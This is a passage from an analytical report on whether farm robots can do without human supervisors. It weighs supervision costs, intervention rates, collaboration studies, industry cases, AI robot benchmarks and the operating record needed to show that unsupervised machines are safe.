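The models also use long time steps, a month in the Harper Adams model and its Indiana version and a week in the Dutch one. Steps of this length can show that a farm has too few working hours in October, but not that a robot stopped the night before it rained. In the 40-hectare illustration, one such stop cost more than three times as much as the supervision, travel and other downtime combined. For a farmer with heavy soil and few dry days, fast responses are therefore likely to be worth more than the models suggest.

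Accidents are harder to price. The Harper Adams model includes annual insurance at 1% of the price of a tractor or combine, but no separate cost for injuring someone. Full-time supervision costs £17.40 an hour more than supervision for 13% of the time. If an accident cost £1 million in total, the extra supervision would pay for itself if it prevented one accident in about 57,000 robot-hours. 100 robots each working 600 hours a year would reach that total in less than a year.

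Nobody has enough injury data to say whether the true rate is higher or lower than that. An insured farmer would also pay only part of the cost, while the injured person might bear much of it. The range of 13% to 85% is therefore an estimate of what is profitable for the farmer, and a regulator can't treat it as a range of safe levels.

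## Whether farm robots can do without a supervisor

A farm robot that needed no supervisor would spare the farmer the wages, the trips to the field and the interrupted evenings. Whether that is realistic depends on what the robot has to do alone. Finishing one task, such as cultivating a field overnight, is much easier than working through a whole season, and running a farm without people is harder still.

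### One night, one season, one farm

If a machine stops at random and needs a person once every T hours on average, its chance of working t hours without help is e^(−t/T). The table gives this chance for an 8-hour night, a 600-hour season, and a farm where five machines each work 600 hours. In the field-robot levels, the longest gap between interventions is 8 hours at level 3, and level 5 begins at 72 hours.

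| Work done without help | Chance if T is 8 hours | Chance if T is 72 hours | T needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one night | 37% | 89% | 156 hours |
| One machine, one season | Practically zero | 1 in 4,000 | 11,700 hours |
| Five machines, one season | Practically zero | Practically zero | 58,500 hours |

A robot that has just reached level 5 would still need someone on about one night in ten. The last row covers only fieldwork, not other farm jobs such as mending fences and selling grain.

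Machinery companies mostly talk about automating single tasks, and they keep a person involved. In GZH's *Tira o operador da cabine e coloca no tablet* (2026), José Bueno, a sales director at Agco's technology company PTx, describes "assisted autonomy", in which the operator leaves the cab, monitors the work on a tablet and may look after three to five machines. AGCO's *OutRun™* (2026) announces a bigger aim of autonomy throughout the crop cycle by 2030. But farmers who use the company's driverless tillage kit still plan, monitor and manage the work remotely, so the company seems to be aiming to do without drivers for the whole season, which is much easier than doing without supervisors.

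In CropLife's *From Autosteer to Autonomy*, an analyst at RaboResearch, a bank's research arm, defines an autonomous machine as one that works without an operator or an on-site supervisor. This definition also allows for a remote supervisor. The article uses the phrase "if ever" when it mentions full autonomy, which leaves open whether it will arrive.

Solinftec's small, solar-powered Solix robot is meant to stay in one field throughout the growing season, according to Reichenberger in *Farm Robots May Be More Common as Autonomy Hurdles Remain*. It takes about a week to cover the field, looking for problems and treating some of them with a spray tank or an insect zapper. Gackstetter, von Bloh and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing in *Autonomous field management* that research should aim to grow a whole crop without human labour.

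Few people argue that a whole farm can do without a supervisor. James Szabo, a contributor to a 2026 industry report, suggests that fully autonomous farms could be several decades away (FarmingUK, *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*).

### Reasons for keeping a supervisor

People give at least nine reasons why farm robots will go on needing supervision. Some are much better than others.

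| Reason | Kind | Is it weakening? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing soil, weather and crops | Technical | Yes, especially for recognising plants |
| Dust, mud and hidden obstacles | Technical | Partly; software can't see through mud |
| People and animals in the field | Technical and legal | Yes for detection, but proof is scarce |
| Blocked or broken implements | Technical | Slowly |
| Refilling and road transport | Economic, and legal on roads | Mainly for small robots that stay in one field |
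| Judging the quality of the work | Technical | Yes, where a sensor can measure the result |
| Weak connectivity | Technical and economic | Yes, as machines do more of their computing on board |
| Small markets for crop-specific machines | Economic | Perhaps, if one control system can learn many jobs |
| Liability | Legal | Little so far |

Researchers see changing conditions as a major obstacle for farm robots. Adamides and Edan (2023), in *Human–robot collaboration systems in agricultural tasks*, reviewed 27 projects from 21 years and concluded that complex, unstructured surroundings still limited what robots could do on farms. Dörr, Fairclough and colleagues (2019), in *Scouting the Autonomous Agricultural Machinery Market*, consulted 15 experts, who thought people adapted to new conditions better than machines did but expected engineers to solve this eventually.

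Even then, software could tell crops from weeds very well. Dörr and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on 180 images identified every maize plant and mistook at most 4% of weeds for maize. A weeder that misses one weed in 25 doesn't need anyone watching it. However, the study took place under normal conditions, and the weeds looked quite different from the maize.

Fields are also easier for autonomous machines than some other outdoor workplaces. In iVT International's *Industry panel charts the road ahead for off-highway autonomy*, Stefano Fiorati of the machinery maker CNH points out that a field is a defined environment, whereas construction machines change the ground they work on. The cabless tractor CNH has developed for vineyards and orchards can steer by laser sensors and cameras where there is no satellite positioning.

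If mud covers a camera lens, software can detect that the picture has gone dark and stop the machine, but someone then has to wipe the lens unless the maker fits a washer. A supervisor watching the video adds little when tall grass hides a fawn from the camera, because the supervisor can't see it either. The farmer has to search the field beforehand, perhaps with a thermal camera on a drone.

Bueno gives the example of a dog that runs in front of the machine, where the camera can see it. The machine stops, and continues by itself a few seconds later if the dog has gone. It alerts a person only if the dog stays, so the urgent step of stopping doesn't depend on a person. Better recognition could next let the machine decide whether to restart when something is still in the way, although TechRadar notes that it can be hard to tell an animal from something blowing across the field.

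In Bueno's other example, a shank breaks on a subsoiler, an implement that loosens deep soil. A tractor with better recognition would detect the damage sooner, but someone would still have to go out and fix it. Tougher parts would make breakages rarer, whether or not the tractor had a driver.

Cost is one obstacle to automating refilling and transport. An engineer could design an automatic refuelling station, but few farmers would buy one for every field. Solix avoids the problem by running on sunlight and staying in the field. A large planter can't do this because it uses too much seed to go without refilling, and it has to travel between fields on public roads, where the law limits what it may do alone.

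Machines may become better than people at some kinds of inspection. Gackstetter and colleagues point out that a farmer can check only samples of a field, while sensors can cover all of it and detect light that people can't see. This could reveal a crop disease early. Sowing depth is harder to check because the seed is underground.

Some supervision may continue out of habit. Jackson, a vice-president at CNH, reports in *Why trust, not novelty, drives automation adoption* that farmers testing the company's driverless tractors go straight to the front camera to see what the tractor "sees". She expects trust to grow in small steps, as it did with automatic steering. If she is right, farmers will look less often as the machines run for more hours without trouble. That would save time but also bring the over-trust that makes Level 2 drivers look away.

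A remote supervisor can't do anything without a signal, so weak connectivity is an odd reason for keeping a remote supervisor. Where the signal is weak, the farmer has to either send someone to the field or buy a machine that can work unsupervised. The industry report that FarmingUK covers recommends machines that process information on board and keep working safely when the connection fails.

Small markets make it expensive to remove the last few reasons a farm robot needs human help. CropLife describes a fragmented market in which different machines do different field tasks. Naïo Technologies, a French maker, had more than 400 robots in the field in early 2024, spread over four types. If teaching a robot to clear its own blockages cost €10 million (an invented figure), that would add €25,000 to the cost of each robot across 400 robots, but only €250 across 40,000. A maker with 400 robots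 to sell would find it cheaper to let the farmer clear the blockages.

Liability has changed the least. CropLife reports that uncertainty about safety rules holds back sales and that companies must show that their machines are safe. Clearer law might not allow less supervision, because the EU rules that start in January 2027 require certain machines to have an active supervisory function. A maker that advertised a robot as needing no supervisor would also find it harder to blame a supervisor for an accident.

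### How much human help adds

The best-known evidence for human help comes from melons. Bechar and Edan (2003), in *Human‐robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, used images taken in the field to test how well people and software could find targets together. There were four arrangements:

- A person marked the targets alone.
- The software suggested targets, and the person approved the correct ones and added any it had missed.
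- The software marked the targets, and the person removed mistakes and added any it had missed.
- The software marked the targets alone.

*Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review by Benos, Moysiadis and colleagues (2023), reports that a person and software working together performed 4% better than the person alone and 14% better than the software alone. If both figures are relative gains, the person alone did about 10% better than the software alone. It was normal in 2003 for the software to do worse.

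A person adds less as the software improves. Suppose someone checking the images finds 60% of the melons that the software missed. If the software finds 85% of all the melons by itself, checking adds 9 percentage points. If the software finds 98%, checking adds only 1.2. The person must still be paid, and in later simulations from the same line of research, slow human decisions strongly affected performance.

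Benos and colleagues found 32 studies of people and robots working together on farms, and they conclude that cooperation gave the best results throughout. In one vineyard trial, a person and a robot choosing targets together halved the amount of spray used. Much of that saving probably came from spraying only the targets, which good software could also do alone. In a study of strawberry harvesting, five robots improved efficiency by 10.2% by carrying trays for 25 pickers, but this gain came from robots helping people, so it doesn't show that robots need a supervisor.

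The overall conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Most of the studies used simulations, and some studies with participants relied on the researchers themselves or a few students. The reviewers rated all 32 studies as high quality, but for 18 they answered "can't say" to all five questions about participants and left those questions out of the rating. Several studies proposed designs or guidelines without comparing a robot with and without help.

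A more recent simulation shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of VR-Enabled Robots and Human Operators for Targeted Disease Management* (Seyyedhasani, Udekwe and Qadri, 2025) compared a person on foot with remotely assisted robots that found and treated diseased vines. In the first version, a robot helped by an operator in a virtual-reality headset treated the vines up to 65% faster than the person, although the person was faster overall. The robot had stored the location of each diseased spot, while the simulated person had to walk the whole vineyard again.

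Real vineyard workers can mark a vine with tape or a GPS pin. In a revised simulation, the researchers let the person do this too and follow the same efficient route as the robot. They ran 400 trials for each number of diseased spots. The table gives the average times for 30 spots.

| | Finding the spots | Treating them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on foot | 3 h 00 min | 46 min | 3 h 46 min |
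| Robot, operator with headset | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 20 min | 6 h 09 min |
| Robot, operator with ordinary screens | 4 h 39 min | 1 h 18 min | 5 h 57 min |

The robot with the headset operator took 63% longer than the person, mostly because it drove at 0.9 m/s while the person walked at 1.4 m/s. The researchers give the gap as 48% because they divide it by the average of the two times. On that measure, the gap fell to 10% when the speeds were equal, and to 36% when the person gradually tired.

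This simulation can't show how much human help adds, because it didn't include a robot working without help. It also compares how long the job takes rather than how much labour it uses. The robot drove and treated easy spots by itself, and an operator helped for 54 seconds with each spot hidden by leaves. Even if all 30 spots were hidden, the operator would be needed for only 27 minutes of a job lasting just over six hours. If the operator could do other work in between, the slower robot would save a lot of labour. The simulation also assumed that treatment worked, so it doesn't show whether a person or the robot would leave the vines healthier.

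### Raven's step back

Raven Industries, a farm-technology company owned by CNH, found that a working driverless machine isn't enough. In August 2021 it demonstrated a driverless tractor and grain cart near Decatur, Illinois. A grain cart collects grain from a combine while both are moving, so the tractor pulling it has to stay in position beside the combine. Raven's tractor did this with an empty cab. The company was about to supply the system to paying customers for that autumn's harvest.

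Two years later, Raven returned to Decatur with a system that needed a driver. Reichenberger reports that the driver took the tractor towards the combine and gave the go-ahead, after which the system took over. On Raven's scale, the company had moved back from stage 4 (supervised autonomy) to stage 3 (operator-assisted autonomy).

Eric Shuman, Raven's general manager, said that customers had been slower to accept the technology than the company expected, because they needed to see enough repetitions before they were comfortable with an empty cab. This explanation avoids blaming Raven's own product, and Reichenberger also mentions difficulties with the technology and hardware. But it fits what other companies found. FarmWise removed self-driving from its weeding machine because it made the machine too complicated and expensive. Carbon Robotics did the same with its laser weeder, citing safety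 rules and farm systems that couldn't exchange data.

Both companies kept the software that distinguishes weeds from crops but went back to having a person drive a tractor that pulls the machine. For them, only the difficult judgement of identifying weeds was worth automating. A farmer who already owns a tractor gets most of the benefit at a lower price.

The Raven case doesn't show that grain carts need drivers, because Agco has since brought out a driverless kit for them. The kit won an engineering prize in 2025. Bueno says the combine driver calls the tractor over from the cab. This keeps a supervisor close by without adding anyone to the harvest crew. Farmers may accept that arrangement more easily than a tractor that nobody in the field is responsible for.

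### The case for full autonomy

Robotic milking is the best precedent for farm robots that work without a supervisor. According to a study by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, farms have used it successfully for several decades, while mobile autonomous equipment is still being developed. A cow walks into the stall when she wants feed, and a robot arm finds her teats, cleans them and attaches the milking cups, day and night, with nobody present. Cows move and no two are the same shape, so variability alone doesn't make a farm job impossible to automate.

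Milking robots have advantages that field robots lack, however. They stay in one place with power, water and a wired connection, and the cows come to them. After decades of success, they have replaced the person who did the milking, but dairy farmers still supervise them, answering alarms, replacing worn parts and fetching cows that don't turn up.

Expensive labour led farmers to buy larger machines, which work best in large fields with a single crop. Gackstetter and colleagues argue that small robots that needed no labour could make small, varied fields worthwhile, and these support more wildlife. They cite potential savings of more than 85% of pesticide from spraying individual weeds, and 45% of nitrogen fertiliser from adjusting the dose to each part of a field. Software could also weigh yield, pollution and wildlife separately for every few square metres, which a farmer can't do.

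The argument depends on supervision being almost free, since small fields require machines to be moved and set up more often for the same area. It also depends on combining many technologies. Gackstetter and colleagues acknowledge that most of these technologies had got beyond proof of concept, but nobody had yet joined them into one fully autonomous process. They still lacked reliability in varied conditions and standard ways to exchange information. Software that balances yield against wildlife also still needs someone to decide how much each is worth.

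General-purpose AI is improving very quickly and may supply some of what is missing. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes.

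According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It averaged 71 points out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The original GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months before the test, scored 46.1. Farm-robot makers have spent years on improvements smaller than the one between these two models.

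Better control software can also improve results without a new model. In a separate experiment, Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. When researchers let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, its success rate rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

In the humanoid tests, all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but they placed only five dishes in 90 dishwasher attempts and never got any laundry into the washing machine. They had particular trouble grasping things. In an extra test with a fragile dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

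None of the tasks took place on a farm, and a benchmark score does not reliably predict how a robot will perform in new surroundings. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost every floor but not on one thick, high-friction carpet, and a wet field has unexpected conditions that are harder to handle.

Speed is another limit. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the September model paused for seconds before moving and was far too large to run on board a robot. These are serious problems for a model that steers a tractor, but a stopped tractor can wait ten seconds for a decision. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller.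 A similar model could supervise the tractor remotely, using the camera picture to decide whether the "branch" is a shadow.

This is probably the strongest argument against the claim that farms will always need human supervisors, but it applies to only part of a supervisor's work. In the earlier fleet, each machine stops hourly, one stop in five needs an 18-minute visit, and the fan-out is 11. If AI handled every screen fix perfectly, each machine would need a person about once every five hours, and the fan-out would rise to 300 ÷ 18 + 1, or about 18. That is a large improvement, but someone would still have to drive out and pull wet straw from the cultivator. Replacing that person would take a robot that can grasp and handle things well, which is where the models did worst.

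### Forecasts and the people who make them

The report that FarmingUK covers is *Fields of the Future*, published by the technology company Hexagon. Bernardo de Castro, a vice-president at Hexagon, thinks that mainly autonomous machinery could start to appear at dealers within five to ten years. This is compatible with Szabo's forecast that fully autonomous farms are several decades away, because a tractor that cultivates alone may still need a farmer to drive it to the field, refuel it and repair it. The report predicts that such hybrid machines will come first, some of them converted from tractors that farmers already own.

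Nearly everyone involved in the report has a commercial interest in driverless machinery. Hexagon makes positioning equipment for driverless machines and supplies the antennas and correction signals for AgXeed's robots. The contributors include the machinery brands Fendt (part of Agco), Horsch, Bateman, Househam and AgXeed. These companies benefit if farmers believe that driverless machinery is coming soon, and also if farmers believe it will come gradually, because then a hybrid tractor is a sensible purchase today. The forecasts may still be right, but the report is weak evidence for any particular date.

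Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In 2019, Dörr and colleagues reported a prediction that supervised groups of robots could replace strawberry pickers in about five years. Five years later, CropLife described the farm-robot industry as still in its infancy after 25 years of development. Picking speed was evidently not the main obstacle, since robots could already pick 30 strawberries a minute in 2019, compared with 15 to 20 for a person.

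Those misses may be a poor guide to the next decade, because the earlier robots lacked general-purpose AI. De Castro's estimate of five to ten years looks reasonable for tasks such as tillage, where farmers can already buy driverless systems. Faster progress in AI makes the estimate of "several decades" for a farm without people more doubtful, but there is no good basis for a shorter one until robots can do the repairs.

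### The record needed to remove a supervisor

A farmer can decide whether one task needs a supervisor without knowing which forecasts are right. Suppose a tractor cultivates overnight, and the farmer wants to stop taking alerts and check the field in the morning instead. The farmer needs to know how often the tractor stops, whether it could hurt someone, and whether it does bad work without reporting it.

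Stops are the easiest to measure. If a machine works for n hours without needing anyone, the average time between interventions is at least n ÷ 3, with 95% confidence. For a 95% chance of an uninterrupted night, that average has to be 156 hours. Showing that a machine reaches it would take about 470 hours of work without an intervention, or about 740 hours with one. A busy farm could record that many hours in a season or two. The record has to include every action a person took, even tapping "continue" after a false alarm, because nobody will be there to tap it. In a dry August the farmer might accept a worse record, since a stopped tractor would lose only one night's work.

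Showing that farm robots are safe without a supervisor takes far more operating hours than one farm can supply. In the cost calculation, full-time supervision could pay for itself if a £1 million accident happened once in about 57,000 robot-hours. Showing with the same confidence that accidents are rarer than this takes 171,000 robot-hours without one. A hundred robots each working 600 hours a year would need nearly three years to reach that total, and a single robot would need 285 years, so only makers, or farms that pool their records, can produce this evidence. Supervised hours count only if the records also include every accident the supervisor prevented.

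Testing whether a farm machine detects people is quicker with staged encounters than in normal field work. Suppose someone walks into the machine's path once every 200 hours, and the machine fails to detect one person in 1,000. It would then miss someone about once in 200,000 hours. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a maker needs 3,000 staged encounters without a miss. At ten minutes each, these would take 500 hours. The tests should use dummies that crouch, lie down or stand behind tall weeds, in dust and at dusk as well as in sunshine.

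Staged tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of. Agni Biswas, a control engineer on the iVT International panel, argued that the biggest challenge is finding the conditions in which a system fails. The record should therefore include the soil, slope, weather, crop and implement for each hour of operation. A thousand hours on dry, flat ground are little evidence of how a machine will perform on a wet hillside, and a major software update can make part of an old record irrelevant.

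Bad work is the easiest problem to miss because a machine can't record a fault it doesn't detect. Someone has to inspect the field after each job and compare the results with the machine's report. A few unreported faults may be acceptable in tillage, since the farmer can cultivate a missed strip the next day. Far fewer are acceptable in planting, because a missed row is harder to fix.

Night tillage in a closed field could plausibly meet this standard before planting or spraying does. The farmer would still have to bring the tractor, fill it with diesel and check the work. Where the law requires a supervisor, an excellent record wouldn't remove that duty, but it would give a maker or a growers' association much better evidence to offer when asking the regulator to change the rule.
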